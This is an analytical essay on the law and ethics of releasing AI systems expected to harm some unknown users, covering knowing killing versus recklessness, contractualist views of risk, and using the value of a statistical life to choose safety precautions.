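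These cases suggest that repeating an act, or exposing more people to a given risk, doesn't make a person more culpable merely because it becomes nearly certain that someone will be harmed. To explain why the trapped worker's case is so different, Simons adds what he calls a *special stringency* principle, under which knowingly imposing a high, concentrated risk of serious harm on a person or small group is presumptively unjustifiable and highly culpable. The money the builder saves doesn't excuse imposing that risk, even if the same sum would have been too much to spend on preventing one statistical death.

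None of this depends on the builder knowing which worker is trapped. It matters only that someone below is almost sure to die if the machine moves.

The special stringency principle describes the line between the cases very well, but it doesn't explain why concentrating a risk should make it so much worse. That explanation has to come from moral philosophy.

### Where to draw the boundary

Whether harm looks certain also depends on how much activity one counts at once. Suppose a system has a billion users and, for each user, a one in 100 million chance of causing a death each year, with the risk spread evenly over the year.

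| What one counts | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All users for a day | 0.027 | 2.7% |
| All users for a week | 0.19 | 17% |
| All users for a year | 10 | 99.995% |

If near certainty of causing a death made the developer a knowing killer, it would be one when judged over the year but not over any single week. The result would also depend on how users were divided among companies. A hundred developers with ten million users each would each have a 9.5% chance of killing someone in a year, so none of them could be practically certain of a death. If they merged, the new company would count as a knowing killer, even though the danger to each person had not changed.

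This is a good argument against treating near certainty as enough, but its force is limited because the law routinely divides continuous activity into units, and some units are more natural than others. A software release is naturally a single act. It has a date, a meeting and a forecast that somebody approved, and it may expose hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. The speeding driver's forty years of commuting are thousands of separate decisions, so the comparison gives a developer little support. The developer has to rely on the principle about exposing more people.

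That principle holds up fairly well for a release. If a one-in-100-million risk is acceptable to a user in exchange for what the system offers, it's hard to see why it would become unacceptable because 999,999,999 other people accepted the same trade-off. But this assumes that having more users doesn't give the developer better ways to reduce the risk, and with software it often does.

Simons's principles also have limits of their own:

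- **Harm thresholds.** Some acts are harmless singly and harmful together, as when a river can absorb one discharge of waste but not fifty. Repetition then changes the risk itself. A chatbot that encourages emotional dependence may work like this, since one such reply probably does little and several months of them could do serious damage to the same person.
- **Repeated fault.** Ten negligent acts are worse than one, even if the tenth is no worse than the first. Someone who carries on unchanged after several accidents has also learned something about the risk, and may have moved from negligence to recklessness.
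- **Extremely unjustifiable risks.** A man who hides a time bomb in a public square doesn't know whom it will kill, and each resident of the city may have only a tiny chance of being there. He has no acceptable reason for imposing any risk at all, so it would be absurd to let him off lightly because the risk was spread out.

### The case for calling it knowing killing

Heinzerling (2006) takes the opposite view in *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law*, arguing that the moral commitment against knowing killing should play a role in environmental decisions and is incompatible with cost-benefit analysis. A regulator might let factories emit a carcinogen because cleaner equipment would cost more than the predicted deaths are "worth". On Heinzerling's view, the regulator can't treat those deaths as one more cost, any more than a murderer could defend himself by showing that he made a profit.

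The argument is strongest against anyone whose only excuse is not knowing who the victims would be. A person who poisons a bottle of painkillers in a supermarket doesn't know who will buy it, but no court would accept that as a defense. The Code's definition of knowledge also supports Heinzerling, because it requires only a practically certain result. But the poisoner differs from the careful tunnel builder, even though neither knows who will die. The poison serves no legitimate purpose, and it will almost surely kill whoever swallows it.

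A postal service is a harder case for Heinzerling because its vans will kill a few pedestrians over the years, and it offers mostly convenience in return. An ambulance service could at least be defended on the grounds that it saves more lives than it takes. Either running mail vans is knowing killing, or ordinary benefits can sometimes justify predicted deaths. Heinzerling could reply that the commitment applies only when a decision maker refuses an affordable precaution. That is much more plausible, but it is close to the ordinary law of recklessness, under which the careless builder is already guilty.

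In *Climate Homicide*, Arkush and Braman (2024) argue for applying homicide law to harm on a very large scale by prosecuting oil companies over deaths from climate change. They note that prosecutors regularly charge people and corporations whose reckless or negligent conduct causes unintended deaths. They say fossil fuel companies learned decades ago how dangerous their products would be, and worked to mislead the public and block regulation. Their argument doesn't need a court to treat a forecast of deaths as knowing killing, because causing death recklessly can also be homicide.

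The argument faces serious objections. When a heat wave kills someone in Phoenix, thousands of companies and the customers who burned the fuel have contributed to it over a century. Governments licensed the drilling and often subsidized it, and cheap energy has itself saved many lives. Arkush and Braman can answer that a defendant needn't be the only cause of a death to be legally responsible for it, and that permission to sell a product doesn't allow a company to deceive people about it. The answer about deception seems better to me because it identifies something the companies did wrong apart from selling a useful and dangerous product.

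An AI developer would find it harder than an oil company to blame a death on other causes. The developer's own logs may contain the conversation that preceded the death, whereas nobody can trace a heat wave to one company's oil. The developer could still argue that the user chose to act on the advice, or would have come to harm without it.

### One release with a billion users

For the release with ten expected deaths a year among a billion users, a court following comment e would almost certainly not find intent, because a billion people around the world aren't a small class in a localized area. Under Simons's principles, the developer isn't a knowing killer either. A prosecutor could cite the text of the Code, but would be asking the court to put the developer in the same category as the builder who crushed the trapped worker.

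The position changes if the developer learns that nearly all the deaths will be among a small group, like the thousand heart patients in the earlier example. Each of them would then face a risk of about one in a hundred, and the developer could warn them or block the question. That risk is far below the near certainty the trapped worker faced, so special stringency may not fully apply, though it surely would at one in two. Comment e is less helpful here, because a thousand patients scattered over forty countries are a small class but not a localized one. The drafters were thinking of building sites and railways, where a small class is usually also localized, and it's hard to see why the distance between the patients should matter.

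### Why scale still matters

Software fixes often cost about the same no matter how many people use the product. Suppose a $5 million fix would remove a one-in-100-million risk of death for each user. If preventing a death is worth $12 million, which is near the figures US regulators use, the fix is worth 12 cents per user.

| Users | Deaths averted | Value of the harm averted | Cost of the fix per user |
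|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | $120,000 | $5 |
| 42 million | 0.42 | about $5 million | 12 cents |
| 1 billion | 10 | $120 million | half a cent |

A developer with a million users could reasonably leave the flaw alone and spend the money on fixing a more dangerous one. With a billion users, not fixing it means accepting ten deaths to save $5 million, or $500,000 a death. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic form of this reasoning in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. He wrote that omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

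This is compatible with the principle that exposing more people doesn't raise culpability. The larger developer is more blameworthy because it declined a precaution that would have prevented far more harm for its cost, not because it is surer that someone will die. If the only available precaution were a human reviewer at a dollar per user, that precaution would fail the test with either a million users or a billion.

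Developers shouldn't judge precautions week by week, even though dividing up the activity may be a fair way to show that certainty alone isn't blameworthy. With a billion users, the fix averts about $2.3 million of harm each week, so a manager who looked only at the coming week would turn it down, and would do so again the week after.

Testing is also largely a fixed cost, so a test that would be too expensive for a product with ten thousand users may cost little per user for one with a billion. A large developer therefore has less excuse for not knowing its product's failure rate.

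### Recklessness, negligence and what a company knows

For most harmful releases, the more likely charge is that the developer ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk, or should have noticed one. Current civil suits against AI companies also rely heavily on negligence and defective design. A developer that forecasts ten deaths can hardly deny being aware of the risk, so it has to argue that the risk was justified, or at least that going ahead wasn't a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act.

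Courts also need a way to decide how large the risk was. Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, discusses Marjorie Knoller, whose two Presa Canario dogs mauled a neighbor to death. Her liability for murder depended partly on whether keeping the dogs created a high probability of death. Theorists have objected that no objective probability exists. Someone who knew every fact would put the chance at one if the death was going to happen and zero if it wasn't, and there is no principled way to decide which facts an imaginary "reasonable person" would know.

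Johnson reads the Code's phrase "the circumstances known to him" to mean that the jury should calculate the risk from the facts the defendant actually knew. A mistaken belief isn't knowledge, so it doesn't affect the calculation. In a case against an AI developer, the jury would count the failures in the developer's test records and disregard any unfounded confidence the developer had in a safety filter.

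Staying ignorant protects a developer from legal risk less than it might seem. A company that has run no tests still knows that similar models fail and that a billion people will use this one, which may be enough to make the risk substantial. Courts can also apply the doctrine of *wilful blindness*. Simons illustrates it with a courier who accepts $200 to carry a locked box for a man he knows to be a marijuana dealer. The courier has the key but never looks inside. Many courts would treat him as knowing what was in the box.

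Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. This rule covers existing facts, such as marijuana in a box or a flaw in a model, but knowledge of a future result still requires practical certainty. If executives strongly suspect that their chatbot recommends lethal doses and cancel the test that would confirm it, a court could find that they knew about the flaw. The prosecutor would still have to prove the executives' state of mind about the deaths, and recklessness would be much easier to prove than knowledge.

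Simons thinks that failing to study a risk can be worse than studying it and getting the answer wrong. He considers a manufacturer that carefully studies a design and wrongly concludes that its benefits slightly outweigh its risks less culpable than one that skips the research to rush the product to market. Jurors may not always agree, as the Ford Pinto litigation suggests. They may also blur the legal categories. Simons describes an experiment by Francis Shen and colleagues in which ordinary people sorted short scenarios into the Code's levels. They could reliably tell purposeful from knowing harm and reckless from negligent harm, but they could not reliably tell knowing from reckless harm, the distinction that separates murder from manslaughter for a developer with a written forecast.

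American courts can also convict someone of murder for a reckless killing that shows extreme indifference to human life, a category between the two. Simons's examples include firing into an occupied car and playing Russian roulette with another person. An ordinary release with a small, justified risk is nothing like these. A developer would come much closer if it knew its model was coaching suicidal users on suicide methods and left it running to protect its growth.

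It can also be unclear what a company knows. An engineer may know the failure rate and a sales manager the number of users, while nobody has multiplied the two to estimate how many people will be harmed. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved an instruction that a bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to find a company guilty by combining what innocent employees separately knew. For serious crimes, the Model Penal Code generally requires that the board or a senior manager authorized the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. That would be easy to show at a company like Anthropic, whose chief executive has to decide whether a risk assessment is adequate before a release.

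Companies sometimes face homicide charges over victims nobody could have named in advance. In November 2018, a worn hook failed on an old power line belonging to the Californian utility PG&E, starting a fire that destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined about $3.5 million. It also agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with the victims of this fire and several others.

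## Whether it is wrong to release a system that will harm someone unknown

The law treats a builder who crushes one trapped worker far more severely than a builder whose tunnel will predictably kill three, but the legal explanation for the difference is weak. Much of the philosophical work on this question belongs to *contractualism*, the theory that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Most contractualists would now probably allow a developer to release a system that will injure some unknown person, as long as everyone exposed to the risk stands to gain more than they risk. They find it harder to justify risks to people who gain nothing and risks that fall mostly on a small group.

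### The technician and the broadcast

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells his example of Jones, a technician who has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we must free Jones, however many people are watching.

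Contractualists reach this answer by comparing complaints one person at a time. Each viewer would lose far less than Jones is suffering, and no single person experiences the viewers' combined annoyance. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's gains and losses, would have to leave Jones where he is if the audience were large enough.

Yet people routinely accept trades like this when they don't know who the victim will be. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, roughly estimates how many deaths result from making in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and these systems make up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to spending, the pollution from making them kills 100 to 330 people a year. The real number could be very different, but it is probably at least one, and few people think airlines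 have a duty to remove the screens.

Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* describes a conflict between our tolerance of tiny risks and our refusal to leave Jones in pain so that others can watch a match. Suppose each of a billion viewers would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of death to watch the end of the match. That seems sensible, since driving to a friend's house to watch it is more dangerous. But together these gambles cause one death on average. Somebody then dies for an evening's entertainment, although we wouldn't let even Jones's pain continue for it.

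### Judging by each person's prospects

The *ex ante* view judges a risky act by what each person could expect beforehand. Johann Frick published an influential defense of it in 2015, and Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes its main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyzes one of each child's legs.
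- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 protects 999,000 children completely and does nothing for 1,000 others, whom the doctors can already identify from their genes.

Vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected toll of 1,000 deaths, but Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3.

Suppose life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8 to one child, Ann, on a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health. Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to her on average, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true for each of the million children. Doctors who choose vaccine 2 can therefore tell every child, including those who later die, that they did what was best for that child given what they knew. If they chose vaccine 3, they couldn't say this to the thousand children it would leave to die.

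A chatbot user who gets useful help every week and faces a one in 100,000 yearly risk of serious injury is in much the same position as Ann. If the help is worth the risk to each user, nobody has a decisive complaint, and adding more users doesn't create one. The ex ante view also explains why concentrating a risk makes it worse, which Simons's special stringency principle leaves unexplained. The worker trapped in the tunnel faces almost certain death, so his complaint is hardly discounted.

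But discounting complaints in this way gives far too much priority to people in known danger. In another of Frick's cases, a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident for 100 others from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but the ex ante view favors the rescue because no other miner's complaint is as strong as the trapped man's. The view still favors the rescue if there are 1,000 other miners and the safety work would save twenty lives on average. Frick concedes that the view goes too far here and suggests adding a separate principle about people's well-being.

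Francis takes the objection further. Suppose we can save either Ted, a Californian, or 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker's risk is only one in ten thousand, so the ex ante view implies that we should save Ted. Francis doubts that Frick's extra principle can help. If it just adds up well-being, enough headaches will outweigh a death. If it is subtle enough to avoid that, it already gives the right answers without the ex ante view.

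Rüger raises a problem that matters more for testing. A villain has put 26 hostages each in a glass box, 25 with thick glass and one with ordinary glass, and you must choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the thick boxes, flying glass will slightly but permanently disfigure the 25 people inside, leaving each at 9.5 out of 10. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside will die. When you can see that Zeta is in that box, contractualists say you must save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and the hostages don't know who is where. Each hostage's average prospect is then 9.62 if he shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante view, you should let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

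A developer could avoid knowing whom its system will harm by never checking which users are in special danger. Frick partly addresses this problem. According to Rüger, he considers a vaccine that won't protect some children, whom doctors could identify with a very expensive test, and says the doctors may skip the test because there are justifiable limits on what they must spend to learn about each child. That reasoning wouldn't excuse skipping a cheap test. If a developer could find the thousand heart patients in the earlier example by having its chatbot ask one more question, it couldn't defend the release by citing the average risk.

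Steuwer would go further and count a complaint in full whenever there is already a fact about who will be harmed, even if nobody can discover it. On this view, a person with an undetectable genetic vulnerability is *doomed*, whereas the victim of a truly random event is *luckless*, because they had a real chance of escaping harm. Rüger doubts that truly random events exist. The distinction would also be hard to apply to a chatbot, because whether a user gets a dangerous answer depends partly on the user's illness, which is already a fact, and partly on random numbers that a computer usually generates by a fixed procedure.

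### Judging by what happens to the victim

On the *ex post* view, we judge a choice by its outcome and count the victim's complaint in full. Michael Otsuka's cases, as Steuwer describes them, show the appeal of this view. To stop a plague, a government must either cause a known man in Florida to lose his leg or expose forty million Californians to a giant roulette wheel that will kill exactly one of them. Otsuka thinks the government should choose the loss of the leg. Nobody can say which Californian would die, but a real person would, and that person would lose more than the man in Florida.

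Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998 but has since moved away from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism illustrates the main objection with a man called Bob, who benefits all his life from living in a city full of cars until a blameless driver kills him. In hindsight, the benefits weren't worth it to him, and nobody else would have lost as much from a ban on driving as he lost by dying. Every large city has people like Bob, so a strict ex post view seems to forbid driving. It would also forbid nearly every widely used AI system. Defenders of the ex post view can reply that people who expect to gain from a risky practice would waive their complaints beforehand, but for those people the view then gives the same answer as the ex ante view.

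The ex post view also has a problem in common with the legal test of near certainty, which is that its verdict can depend on how people are grouped. In Steuwer's example, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger, and the only remedy gives each resident a separate one-in-40-million chance of death. If the state decides for all forty million people, there is a 63% chance that somebody will die, which may be enough to rule the remedy out. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is only about 1%, which may be low enough to allow it. Small enough local authorities could all approve a remedy that the state would have to refuse, even though each person's risk would be the same.

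Francis objects that the ex post view relies on a complaint that nobody has. Suppose a lottery has a hundred million tickets, 99 million people must each take one, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. You can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from a broken finger. There is a 99% chance that somebody will die, so on the ex post view you should stop the lottery, just as if Ted held all 99 million tickets. But if Bill were the only entrant and had a single ticket, we would save the fingers, since we drive people with broken fingers to the hospital even though every trip carries a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian. It is hard to see why Bill's complaint should get stronger because strangers have tickets too, and none of the 99 million entrants faces a 99% risk.

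Rüger defends the ex post view by pointing out that no one suffers the total of many people's headaches, whereas exposing more people to a risk makes it more likely that a real person will die. That seems right, and any acceptable theory has to give weight to that death. But Francis's objection shows that the ex post view does so in the wrong way, by treating many small risks as one person's large risk.

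Some contractualists combine the two views, partly because of a pair of cases from Frances Kamm. Many people would let a city's ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian it killed. But they wouldn't let a driver refuse to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if the delay would kill the five patients on board. Similarly, a developer could be entitled to release a chatbot that will harm some users, but not to ignore a particular user whom its monitoring shows to be in danger.

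*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) argues that the ex ante view also can't show why victims of useful but risky practices should get compensation. If the gamble was fair to Bob beforehand, he seems to have no complaint when he loses. Most of us think a victim's family is still owed something. If that is right, a developer can be justified in releasing a system and still owe compensation to the people it injures.

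### A middle position

*Partial aggregation* allows many smaller harms to outweigh a larger one, but only if each smaller harm is serious enough by comparison. Enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. The usual version sets aside any claim that is trivial next to the strongest claim on the other side, then adds up the rest. It is unclear how this rule should treat a small chance of death, because multiplying the harm by its probability makes the claim look as slight as a headache, even though the person could die.

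Francis's solution is to measure a claim differently at different steps. Suppose somebody faces a probability *p* of a harm of size *H*:

- When we add up claims, this one has weight *pH*.
- It can exclude an opposing claim only if that claim is trivial next to *pH*.
- An opposing claim can exclude it only if the full harm *H* is trivial by comparison.

Standard ex ante theories use *pH* throughout. Because the last rule here uses *H* instead, a small chance of death always counts against a certain death, so the 800 New Yorkers outweigh Ted. The rules also fit both our reactions to the broadcast. Jones's agony is certain, so it excludes the viewers' annoyance. A one-in-a-billion chance of death is too small to exclude anyone's enjoyment, so enough enjoyment can justify the billion gambles.

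The position implies that enough migraines could outweigh the death of one Californian chosen at random, but that no number could outweigh the certain death of a particular Californian. The philosopher Joe Horton finds this combination bizarre. Francis defends it by changing the example of the entertainment systems. Suppose that making them caused no air pollution but leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy every year. It would then be much more plausible that we should stop making them.

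A more serious limitation for AI is that Francis's method for deciding how much risk each person faces works only when the decision maker and the people at risk have the same information. A developer usually knows more than its users about how its system fails, and Francis leaves open how to assess risk when information is unequal.

### Whether equal expected losses deserve equal treatment

Under Steuwer's principle of *equal treatment for equal statistical loss*, two cases should be treated alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the losses are spread across possible outcomes. A developer would therefore have to treat a one-in-ten chance of injuring a thousand people as seriously as a near certainty of injuring a hundred. The reasoning is that a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not other people die too.

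Steuwer doesn't think the ex post view can accept this principle. Suppose a gas has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians and will otherwise harm nobody. The expected toll is one death, as with the roulette wheel. But each Californian has only a one-in-40-million chance of dying, so a contractualist could object to the gas only by adding up millions of tiny complaints, as the utilitarian does with the viewers' annoyance.

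Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, rejects the principle for a different reason. Imagine that you must either fire a revolver at someone, with a one-in-six chance that it is loaded, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected harm is the same, but Zameska says you should destroy the box because we owe justification to actual people, and if the box is empty, firing the gun would endanger someone without protecting anyone else.

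The argument seems to give the same answer even if the box might contain a hundred people. Zameska accepts that this is implausible but attributes it to contractualism's general refusal to add up claims. The result also matters little for most releases, since nearly all the people a chatbot will injure this year already exist. Steuwer's gas case matters more, because a hidden flaw in an AI model has a similar structure. If comparing complaints one at a time makes a small chance of a thousand injuries look unimportant, we have reason to distrust the comparison. Francis's position avoids this problem by giving each person's risk the same weight whether the harms would come separately or all at once.

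### Whether it matters who the victim is

Frick argues that identified people should get priority because a person facing certain death has a stronger claim than a person facing a small risk. Rüger replies that this supports helping whoever is in the greatest danger, whether or not anyone knows who that is. Caspar Hare has tried to show that identification matters in itself, but Rüger isn't convinced. Steuwer thinks facts such as a victim's name, tastes and place of residence are morally irrelevant, and cites Norman Daniels and Otsuka for the idea that statistical victims are actual people who deserve respect.

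Steuwer finds some merit in the case for priority and draws on Hare to explain it. If the government spares the Californians and takes the Florida man's leg, the wheel never spins, and there is usually no fact about whom it would have killed. The man can never learn for whose sake he lost his leg. But he can know that somebody would have died, which seems a good enough reason to take it.

The case for giving priority to people in greater danger is stronger, though Nir Eyal is skeptical of it. Steuwer discusses a wartime story that Anatol Rapoport told but couldn't vouch for. Pilots at an air base in the South Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Their commanders could have raised this to one in two by choosing half the pilots by lot and sending them out with more bombs and too little fuel to return, but they rejected the plan. Steuwer's explanation is that the plan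 would have doomed particular men, while Eyal's is that the commanders would have been killing the pilots themselves instead of leaving it to the enemy. Steuwer replies that it would be just as wrong to let the planes fly if a saboteur had emptied their tanks.

If Eyal is right, spreading a risk thinly should reassure developers less, because their own product does the harm. Either way, there seems to be little reason to favor people merely because someone knows their names. Identification matters mainly because identified people often face a high risk, and because a developer that can identify them can usually do something to protect them.

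### Three releases with the same toll

Suppose three systems each cause 100 serious injuries a year and offer ordinary benefits, such as saved time. The first is a chatbot with ten million users, each of whom faces a one in 100,000 risk and receives benefits that outweigh it. The second is a fleet of delivery robots that imposes the same risk on ten million pedestrians who never order anything. The third is the chatbot described earlier, whose victims all come from a recognizable group of a thousand heart patients. The table shows how each view would probably judge them.

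| View | Users who benefit | Non-users | One recognizable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante (Frick) | Allowed | Allowed if some customer would lose more without the service than a pedestrian risks | Wrong |
| Ex post (Scanlon in 1998) | Wrong, unless users would waive their complaints | Wrong | Wrong |
| Partial aggregation (Francis) | Allowed | Allowed if the total benefits outweigh 100 injuries | Probably wrong |
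| Utilitarian | Allowed | Allowed if the total benefits outweigh 100 injuries | Allowed if the total benefits outweigh 100 injuries |

The ex ante view is surprisingly lenient about the robots. It compares one pedestrian with one customer, however many pedestrians there are, and the pedestrian's one in 100,000 chance of injury may well be a smaller loss than the customer's year without deliveries. Francis's view seems better here because it counts all the pedestrians.

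The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which debris from a passing plane kills an Amish farmer who rejects modern life. Contractualists can say that even the farmer benefits from living in a society that leaves people free to pursue their own goals at some small risk to others. This answer is reasonable when people impose roughly as much risk as they bear, but it is much weaker when a company exposes millions of strangers to a danger and faces nothing similar from them.

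The verdicts on the heart patients assume that the developer can only release the chatbot as it is or withhold it. If the developer could warn these patients or block the dangerous answers, even a utilitarian would say it was wrong to release the chatbot without doing so.

### What a developer has to be able to answer

On all these views except the utilitarian one, the developer has to know how the risk is distributed as well as how large it is, and whether the people at risk are the ones who gain. A chatbot that saves ten lives for each death it causes may be well worth releasing, but for a contractualist, whether the developer can justify the release to the person who dies depends on what that person stood to gain. A utilitarian cares only about the total but still has to check that the benefits are real.

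Whether people accepted the risk depends on what they knew and could do about it. In an example from the encyclopedia, a city must remove hazardous waste and warns everyone to stay indoors. The warnings make one resident curious, so she climbs the barriers and damages her lungs. Scanlon thinks the officials haven't wronged her, because they gave her a good opportunity to avoid the harm. Contractualists would prefer this policy to removing the waste in secret, even if secrecy led to fewer injuries, because officials who hide a danger fail to treat residents as responsible adults. A sentence deep in a chatbot's terms of service gives users much less opportunity to avoid harm, especially during a manic episode, and a pedestrian gets none.

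Finally, the developer has to say whether it could have lowered the risk cheaply. A user may agree that a chatbot is worth a one-in-100-million chance of death and still object if a fix costing half a cent per user would have removed that risk.

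## Putting a value on expected deaths, lives saved and delay

A developer needs some idea of what removing a one-in-100-million risk of death is worth before it can call half a cent per user a cheap price for doing so. Regulators use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL) for this. The VSL works well for choosing precautions against small, widely shared risks, especially when the people at risk also benefit from the product. It can't justify leaving a small group in serious danger, and it is harder to apply when the danger is human extinction.

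### What the value measures

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the idea with an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by one in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them will die. Together they would pay $10 million, so the VSL is $10 million. The general formula divides the average payment by the reduction in risk:

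VSL = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The people in this example are valuing a small reduction in their risk of death, not a life. The VSL doesn't measure what someone would pay to escape certain death, since most people couldn't raise $10 million, or what they would accept in exchange for dying. EPA proposed dropping the term because it made the agency sound as if it were demanding "your money or your life". The agency preferred to give a value per *micro-risk*, a one-in-a-million chance of death. With a VSL of $14 million, avoiding one micro-risk is worth $14.

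Economists estimate the VSL from people's choices or from surveys. Studies of choices usually compare wages in jobs with different death rates, after adjusting for education, experience and so on. If workers earn $1,000 a year more for facing an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death, the VSL is again $10 million. This estimate assumes that the workers know the risks and could have taken safer jobs, and that the adjustments capture every other difference between the jobs. Surveys avoid these problems by asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk. But people often give similar answers for risk reductions of very different sizes. An answer of $100 implies a VSL of $1 million if the reduction is one in 10,000, and $10 million if it is one in 100,000.

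There is plenty of evidence to compare. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) cites an OECD review of 277 studies covering 49 countries.

The latest American figures agree closely. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026), written for the health department, gives a central estimate of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The figure from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, is much lower. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000, or roughly $3 million. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost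 and the rest is financial, such as lost output. The British figure is about a fifth of the American ones, but the difference in incomes is much smaller than that, so most of the gap must come from differences in method.

The health department's threefold range, from $7 million to $21 million per death, is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people a release will harm. The illustrative estimate of injuries from unsafe self-harm replies ran from 2 to 750. When a forecast is that uncertain, choosing a different value within the department's range won't settle the decision.

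For nonfatal injuries, Kearsley values a year of full health at $726,000. This is the VSL divided by 19.5, the number of healthy years a 40-year-old can expect after discounting later years at 3%. An injury that halves someone's quality of life for two years counts as the loss of one healthy year.

### Choosing precautions

The simplest way to use a VSL is to calculate how much harm a precaution must prevent to justify its cost. *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #1* (Little and MacLennan, 2026) does this for a £10,000 grant toward a safer way for ships' pilots to climb between moving vessels. It values preventing a workplace death at about £2.4 million and an injury at £13,301, so the grant breaks even if it ever prevents 0.004 deaths or 0.75 injuries. It is fairly easy to judge whether the grant could plausibly prevent that many, even though nobody can forecast how many it will prevent.

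A developer can do the same with the $5 million software fix discussed earlier. Dividing the cost by $14.1 million gives 0.35 deaths. With a billion users, the fix is worth its cost if it lowers the average user's risk of death by at least one in 2.8 billion. The developer can decide without an accurate forecast of the toll, as long as it is confident that the fix would prevent more than about a third of a death.

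A developer choosing among several precautions should compare the extra cost of each with the extra deaths it prevents. Suppose engineers expect a chatbot to cause 20 deaths a year and propose three levels of protection, each including the one before.

| Protection | Yearly cost | Deaths averted | Cost per extra death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for known dangerous questions | $2 million | 4 | $0.5 million |
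| Filter, plus a second model that checks answers | $20 million | 10 | $3 million |
| Both, plus human reviewers | $200 million | 12 | $90 million |

The first two levels are clearly worth buying. The third adds reviewers, who cost another $180 million and avert only two more deaths, worth $43 million at the health department's highest VSL. The third level seems to pass at that VSL only when the whole package is counted, at a cost of $200 million for 12 averted deaths worth $258 million, and the cheaper measures avert ten of those deaths.

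An estimate of a precaution's benefit should subtract the harm from blocking good answers. If the second model averted six deaths but also kept three people from getting advice that would have saved them, it would cost $6 million per net death averted. That is still worth paying, but a slightly less accurate checker could do more harm than good.

A developer shouldn't treat the value of a statistical life (VSL) as the most it has to spend to prevent one expected death. Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rule requires precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and jurors may dislike a company that took only the precautions its cost-benefit analysis justified.

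### Where the method breaks down

**Concentrated risk.** The VSL comes from choices about small risks. EPA says its rules typically change people's risk of death by up to one in 1,000 a year. Someone who would pay $141 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk probably can't pay $1.41 million to avoid a one-in-ten risk, and might not accept that risk for any sum. Yet ten expected deaths come to $141 million whether the risk is spread over a billion users or falls on the thousand heart patients in the earlier example. A developer should therefore warn or protect any group in serious danger first, and use the VSL only for the risks that remain.

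A policy passes a cost-benefit test if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers, even if they never do. EPA acknowledges that the test ignores who wins and who loses. This matters most for bystanders who gain nothing, like the pedestrians in the delivery robot example. The VSL is also based on what people would pay for more safety, but the pedestrians already had that safety and could ask what the company would pay them to give it up. People usually want more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so a standard VSL probably undervalues the harm to the pedestrians.

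**Children.** In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that set the VSL for people under 18 at about $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission argues that the evidence came from a handful of surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and Orlando, that none dealt with product hazards, and that the value would halve on a child's eighteenth birthday. These are good objections to the number, but they don't show that a child's risk should get the same treatment as an adult's. The commission notes that it can still give children priority as a matter of policy without changing the VSL. An AI developer can do the same, and has a strong reason to, because a 13-year-old can't meaningfully agree that a chatbot is worth the risk.

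**Users in poorer countries.** People with less money pay less for safety, so analysts usually assume that the VSL rises with income. If it is proportional to income, the VSL in a country with a tenth of American income is about $1.4 million. Removing a one-in-100-million risk of death is then worth 14 cents for an American user but 1.4 cents for a user in that country. A developer using these values could therefore fix a dangerous mistake in English but leave the same mistake in Hausa.

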